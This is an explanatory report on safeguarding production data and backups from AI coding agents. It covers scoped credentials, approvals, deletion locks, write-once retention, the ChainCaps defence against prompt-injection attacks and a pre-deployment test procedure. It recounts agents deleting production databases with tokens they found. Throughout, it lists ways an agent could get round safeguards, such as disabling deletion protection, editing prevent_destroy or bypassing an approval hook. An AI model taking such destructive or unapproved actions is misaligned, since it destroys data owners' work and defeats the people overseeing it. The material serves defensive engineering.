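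## Closing the paths and testing before deployment

A team can close an ungated path in several places, from the file where the agent finds a token to the account that holds the backups. Each safeguard requires money, time or some inconvenience, and many can be turned off. If the agent's credential allows it to turn a safeguard off, the agent can still delete the data with one extra step.

Nobody seems to have measured which safeguards work best. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records. On isolating agents, it found incident reports and accounts from single organisations, but no controlled comparison of the practices it recommends. The only direct support for its advice on limiting an agent's blast radius is two Reddit posts. One describes a Railway database wiped in nine seconds, which is probably the same incident as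 the PocketOS deletion.

Jarmak therefore justifies controls by how the failure works. A control is worth adopting if the current permissions allow a serious failure, the control changes the conditions that make that failure possible, and the team can test the result directly. This reasoning is strong for permission checks, which work the same way whatever the agent intends, but weaker for approvals, which depend on somebody paying attention.

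The table lists the main safeguards in the order in which a deletion would meet them.

| Safeguard | Arrow it removes or slows | Main cost | How the agent might undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standing production credentials | From the agent's files to a production token | Somebody has to issue access for each production job | Request a new token, if it has permission |
| Tokens limited by operation, environment and lifetime | From the token to anything outside the task | More tokens to create and track | Create a broader token or edit its own role |
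| Approval outside the agent's reach | From a proposed deletion to the API | Delay and the approver's attention | Find a route that doesn't ask |
| Soft delete at the server | From the request to the loss, which comes later | Storage bills continue during the wait | Shorten the wait or purge the deleted item |
| Deletion lock | From the request to the resource | An extra step for intended deletions | Turn the lock off |
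| Backup in a separate account | From the live account's credentials to the backup | A second bill and a second login | Stop new copies, so the backup goes out of date |
| Write-once retention | From any credential to the backup, until a set date | Nobody can delete the data early, even for a good reason | Use a bypass permission, where one exists |
| Several people's approval for deleting backups | From one person's login to the backup | Two people have to be available | Remove the rule, if one login controls it |

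### Keeping production credentials away from the agent

A standing credential stays valid between jobs, like the token PocketOS had left in a file. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* (2026) describes how companies can use its model Claude throughout software development. Anthropic's lesson on the playbook's deployment advice, *CI/CD integration and deployment*, recommends a sandbox for agent jobs "with no standing production credentials". Each job gets short-lived tokens with limited scope instead.

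A short lifetime doesn't make a broad token safe during the job, because an hour is plenty of time for a nine-second deletion.

Taking away all access to production would cause other problems. In one account Jarmak cites, covering a year of using agents inside a company, agents with too little access reasoned from incomplete information, while broad permissions let small mistakes do a lot of damage. Jarmak suggests treating reading and writing separately. An agent investigating a failed release could read the logs, settings and health checks, but would need a separate token to roll back one service to one version, and that token would expire after the request. The agent's read access still needs limits, because a readable file may contain another token.

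Some providers don't offer tokens this narrow, and Railway has none that can change domains but not delete volumes. Jarmak suggests putting a small service in front of such a platform. For example, PocketOS could have written a program that held the Railway token and accepted only requests to add or remove a domain. The agent could call the program without seeing the token. But PocketOS would have to maintain the program, and an agent that could edit and redeploy it could regain the token's full permissions.

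The same problem arises with any credential that can issue or change other credentials, including one that lets the agent take on a backup administrator's role.

Anthropic's lesson uses an imaginary insurer's website to show how an automated pipeline can keep most of the speed of API calls that take effect at once, which teams may say their scripts need. Each environment has its own deployment server with three tools: release, status and rollback. The staging job has only the staging token, so the production server rejects its requests. In staging, the agent releases a new version without waiting for anyone, and rolls it back if the server error rate on any endpoint exceeds 1 per cent.

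In production, a script called a hook runs before each release and blocks it unless the release manager has authorised the release through a change ticket. If the hook fails to run, Claude Code denies the release. Rollback needs no new approval, since waiting for one could prolong an outage. None of the tools deletes a database, so the pipeline doesn't need an immediate deletion request. A company whose tests create and delete temporary databases can run those tests in a separate account that holds nothing valuable.

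In this example, an agent with a shell might be able to bypass the hook by sending a release request directly with the production token, because the production job still needs that token and the hook runs in the agent's own software. The deployment server could prevent this by checking the ticket itself. Anthropic, which sells the agent, suggests ways to measure whether the approach works but gives no results.

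### Approvals that people read

People who receive many approval requests tend to stop reading them. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis of Claude Code, which found that users approved requests at a high rate and paid less attention as the number of requests grew.

Jarmak recommends asking people to approve decisions rather than individual commands. One approval could cover a fixed plan for deploying one version of one service, while deletions, credential changes and policy changes would each need their own. The approver should see the exact action, its target, the reasons for it and the expected side effects. At the imaginary booking site, a useful request might read: "Delete database db-100 (production, last booking two minutes ago) and its 14 snapshots." A vague request such as "May the agent continue cleaning up?"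 would leave out that the database is in use and that its snapshots would be deleted too.

An approval step can also fail to stop unapproved actions. Scripts could bypass Jarmak's own approval queue because some of the queue's components were missing. In another of Jarmak's systems, a check stopped working when a program it needed wasn't installed, and changes went through without the check.

A team can look for such faults by breaking each part of the approval system in a test environment. The server should refuse the deletion if the approval service is down, the request times out or a reviewer rejects it. If the agent changes the target after approval, the server should require a new approval.

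### Delays and deletion locks

Railway's new 48-hour wait would end at 6 p.m. on Sunday if the deletion began at 6 p.m. on Friday. A company where nobody reads email at weekends needs a longer wait or an alert that reaches someone's phone.

The agent must also be unable to shorten the wait. AWS's Recycle Bin, which can keep deleted disks and snapshots, lets a customer lock a retention rule that covers a whole region. Anyone who wants to weaken a locked rule must first unlock it, which starts a delay of 7 to 30 days that the customer chose when locking it. The rule stays in force during the delay.

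Other locks differ in how easily the same credential can get past them:

| Feature | What it blocks | How to get past it | Could an agent with full access to the account do that? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion protection in Amazon RDS | Requests to delete the database | Turn off the setting with another request | Yes |
| Terraform's `prevent_destroy` | Terraform plans that would delete the resource | Edit the configuration, or delete the resource without Terraform | Yes |
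| S3 Object Lock, governance mode | Permanently deleting a file version before its retention date | Use a special permission and ask for the bypass in the request | Yes |
| S3 Object Lock, compliance mode | The same | Wait for the date or close the AWS account | No, unless it can close the account |
| AWS Backup Vault Lock, governance mode | Deleting backups early | Remove the lock | Yes |
| AWS Backup Vault Lock, compliance mode | The same | Remove the lock during a grace period of at least three days; afterwards, only closing the account works | Only during the grace period, unless it can close the account |

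Deletion protection in RDS is free and stops a single mistaken delete request. If it had been on at DataTalks.Club, AWS would have refused to delete the course database, though `terraform destroy` could still have removed the servers and network. After receiving the error, an agent might have turned the protection off and tried again. Turning it off uses the same type of request as changing a database's size or backup schedule, so a team can't forbid that request without getting in the way of maintenance. It is safer to deny the agent permission to delete databases and also keep deletion protection on to guard against people's mistakes.

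Terraform's `prevent_destroy` is a line in a configuration file, and agents are often asked to edit such files, so an agent could remove it. The setting still catches accidental replacements. In the session where an agent replaced a website's user pool, for example, `prevent_destroy` would have made Terraform stop with an error.

The `prevent_destroy` setting disappears if somebody removes the resource's whole block from the configuration. If the booking site's founder combines a state file that lists db-100 with a configuration that no longer mentions it, Terraform will plan to delete db-100, and `prevent_destroy` won't block the deletion. A mismatch between files also caused the DataTalks.Club incident.

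Providers change these features, so a team should check the current documentation and use the agent's own role to try turning each one off on a disposable resource.

### Backups that one login can't erase

Moving backups to a separate account protects them only if no single credential controls both accounts. In AWS, a company can group its accounts into an organisation run from a management account. When the company creates a new account within the organisation, AWS by default adds a role that gives the management account administrator access. An agent with a powerful token from the management account could therefore reach both the live data and the backups.

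If the live server sends its backups out, it needs a login for the backup account, and an agent on that server may be able to read that login. To avoid this, the backup account can fetch the data itself, using a read-only login to the live database. In either case, an agent could stop the copying by mistake, so somebody should get an alert when the newest backup is more than a day old.

S3 Object Lock prevents anyone from overwriting or permanently deleting a stored version before a set date. In governance mode, however, anyone with the bypass permission can get around this protection, and a role that permits every S3 operation includes that permission. Governance mode therefore does little against an agent with an administrator's token.

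Compliance mode applies even to the root user, the login with the most authority in an AWS account, so nobody can correct a mistake. If the founder sets the retention to ten years instead of ten days, she has to pay for ten years of storage or close the account. Customers' personal data also stays in the backup until the retention period ends, which may conflict with a legal duty to erase it. A retention of a few weeks limits both problems and still gives a small company time to discover a deletion.

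Compliance mode leaves two gaps. A bucket's default retention applies only to new files, so an agent that can change the default could leave later backups unlocked. A locked backup is also useless if somebody deletes its encryption key. AWS waits 7 to 30 days before deleting such a key, and using a separate key in the backup account keeps the backups from depending on the production key.

Some services can require a second person to approve dangerous backup operations. In Microsoft's Azure Backup, a Resource Guard can control actions such as turning off soft delete or deleting backup data. A backup administrator then needs permission from the Resource Guard's owner to perform them. The protection fails if the same login controls both the backups and the Resource Guard, so Microsoft's design calls for separate owners.

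A small company may not have a second administrator. Write-once retention suits it better, because it blocks deletion until a set date and nobody has to be on call.

### Limits that travel with the data

Giving each tool narrow permissions doesn't prevent harmful combinations of tools. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with capability attenuation, which allows the permissions attached to a piece of data to shrink but never grow as the data passes through a chain of tools.

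In their example, an agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches public figures from the web, summarises both and emails the summary. Every call is permitted, but the email reveals salaries. ChainCaps gives each value a budget, which is the set of outside actions it may still contribute to. If tool t turns the inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y, the budget of y is:

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

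The symbol ∩ keeps only what both sets contain, and Pass(t) is the full set of uses that the tool's output can be allowed. Suppose the salaries may only appear on screen, while the public figures may appear on screen or go out by email. The summary then gets a budget of {screen}, and ChainCaps blocks the email. An intersection can't add anything, so any action that ChainCaps allows must have been in the original budget of every source that contributed to it. A signed, single-use token can authorise an exception.

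A model may mix anything it has read into its next request, so ChainCaps also keeps one budget for the whole conversation and narrows it with each new input. This caution blocks some legitimate work. Resetting the budget between tasks reduced wrongful blocks from 45 to 20 per cent of difficult legitimate cases.

Jiang and colleagues put ChainCaps between agents and their MCP tools. They ran 56 attack tasks and 26 ordinary tasks three times with each model:

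| Model | Attacks that succeeded without ChainCaps | Attacks that succeeded with it | Ordinary tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

The check added a median of 0.13 milliseconds to each tool call. Its success depended heavily on the manifests, the files that describe what each tool and data source may do. In a separate comparison, the check blocked every attack when experts wrote the manifests and 90.9 per cent when they were written with a checklist. With naive manifests, it blocked only 27.3 per cent and stopped half of the ordinary tasks.

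The researchers also replayed recorded attacks, but these results are harder to interpret. ChainCaps blocked 24.4 to 63.1 per cent of the recordings, compared with 3.0 to 24.4 per cent for simplified versions of two earlier defences. The paper describes the recordings as attack attempts, but the share ChainCaps blocked is close to the share of attacks that succeeded without any defence, so many recordings may contain no completed attack to block.

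ChainCaps could in principle limit a stray token. If a manifest allowed PocketOS's token to contribute only to domain changes, using it to delete a volume would exceed the budget. Nobody has tested this, since the study's attacks mostly involve data theft and code injection. PocketOS would also have needed to know what to write in the manifest. Most of the remaining failures involved hostile instructions hidden in data, shell commands or scripts saved for later, and ChainCaps can't track everything a shell does. It therefore suits an agent with a fixed set of tools better than a coding agent with a terminal.

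Such checks are needed even with good models. In these results, far fewer attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 than against Sonnet 4, but a quarter still did, and the more expensive Opus 4.6 did slightly worse. Later models may do better, and attack rates are a weak guide to how often agents cause accidents. Jarmak also reports a test by Zhou and colleagues with planted risks, in which agents finished the job but did something unsafe in 66.22 per cent of 6,560 runs. Finishing a task well is therefore poor evidence that an agent did it safely. Even a perfect model wouldn't remove the need for locks, because people also delete the wrong volume, as one Railway customer did.

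### A test procedure before deployment

The following procedure combines the methods from earlier sections with Jarmak's boundary tests. Each step leaves a record that someone outside the team can check.

| Step | What the team does | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | Lists the agents, tools, readable credentials, data and backups | A dated list with each credential's owner and scope, but not the secret itself |
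| 2. Graph | Draws what can invoke, obtain or change what | A saved graph with a source for each arrow |
| 3. Search | Looks for ungated paths and for credentials that can destroy every copy | The paths and credential sets found |
| 4. Repair | Adds safeguards and repeats the search | Results before and after, and who approved each change |
| 5. Trial | Tests the permissions and the agent in a replica | The server's refusals and the agent's session logs |
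| 6. Restore | Rebuilds the service from the independent backup against the clock | Start and end times, and the age of the newest restored record |
| 7. Repeat | Reruns the affected steps when tools, tokens or backup rules change | A dated entry linking each change to its test results |

The trial runs in a replica, which is a separate account with the same permission rules as production but with invented data and dummy credentials that work nowhere else. The replica should have no network route to production.

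The team first tests the permissions with a script, without a model. Jarmak recommends checking both that forbidden actions fail and that permitted ones succeed. The script uses the agent's ordinary identity to attempt a forbidden write, which the server must refuse. It then uses a temporary identity with extra authority, which must succeed at the one action it exists for and fail at similar destructive actions. If the team checked only the refusals, it could approve a setup in which nobody can carry out an emergency repair.

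The team then gives the agent ordinary tasks with realistic faults, such as a rejected password, a full disk or a database that won't start. The team also leaves a dummy token in an unrelated file. If the agent uses the token, the team can use the log to trace how the agent reached it and add any missing arrow to the graph.

A run without mistakes proves little. If r is again the share of tasks with an unrequested destructive step, setting the chance of n clean tasks, (1 − r)^n, to 5 per cent gives a useful approximation:

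r ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 clean runs. A server's permission rule needs far fewer tests, because it should refuse the same request every time until somebody changes the setup.

The team should test the restore from an empty account using only the recovery logins, since a real deletion might leave nothing else. They should measure how long customers wait for the service to return and how much recent data is missing. If the booking site exports its database at 2 a.m. and loses it at 5 p.m., 15 hours of bookings are gone even if the restore takes only an hour. The measured wait should include the time needed to find the founder if only she has the login.

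Jarmak advises repeating the permission tests after any change to a role, a scope, an API endpoint or a way of passing authority to another program. Providers can make such changes too, so running the tests on a schedule is useful even when the team hasn't changed anything.

Small firms may not have the staff for all this. Jarmak accepts that a small team can drop most of what the book recommends, but lists separating everyday authority from recovery authority as one of four essentials. The booking site could start with a nightly export to another provider, a few weeks of write-once retention, and one timed restore. Next it could remove production tokens from the developers' laptops. The backup should come first because it also protects against paths the team hasn't found.

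### How an insurance framework scores PocketOS

Leung and colleagues propose a framework called CER for judging whether a company could pass an AI-related loss on to an insurer. It rates the control boundary (C), the evidence for reconstructing events (E) and the insurance response (R), each from 0 to 3. PocketOS gets C0, E2 and R1.

| Dimension | Reason for PocketOS's score | What would raise it |
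|---|---|---|
| Control boundary: 0 | Written rules existed, but the agent could reach a token that deleted production and its backups | Putting production credentials, deletion APIs and backups out of the agent's reach or behind independent approval, and storing backups outside production's blast radius |
| Evidence: 2 | The public record suggests that investigators could reconstruct the main events | Keeping matching records of prompts, tool calls, credential use, approvals, backups and losses |
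| Insurance: 1 | Existing types of policy might cover the loss, but no public record shows that one did | A policy that expressly covers this kind of loss, with its backup conditions met |

The framework rates any case with C0 as "Unbounded", whatever its other scores, so better logs or insurance wouldn't have changed PocketOS's rating. Written rules and prompts don't count towards C. Human review counts only partly, but an approval counts as a technical control if the system refuses to act without authorisation from a separate identity.

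Railway's 48-hour delay would probably raise C only to 1 under the framework's definitions, because the agent could still start a deletion without needing approval. If PocketOS reached C2 with its other scores unchanged, it would be rated "Controlled and retained", meaning the company had the agent under control but still carried the financial risk itself. The risk counts as ready to transfer only if all three scores are at least 2.

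The C0 score is well supported, since PocketOS and Railway agree that the token could delete the volume with a single request. The E2 score is more of a guess, because neither company has published its logs. Leung and colleagues count backups in a separate region as outside production's blast radius, but a separate region doesn't protect them from a token that works in every region. A better test is whether the backups are in a separate account or under write-once retention.

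Leung and colleagues haven't checked whether different assessors would give the same scores, nor have they compared the scores with a large set of insurance claims. They also warn that a company scoring itself has a reason to keep only the records that make it look good. The refusals, session logs and restore times from the test procedure would give an outside assessor better evidence. Those records may contain customers' personal data, so the researchers recommend keeping only what an investigation would need, replacing names with codes, and limiting how long the records are kept based on how long a claim remains possible.
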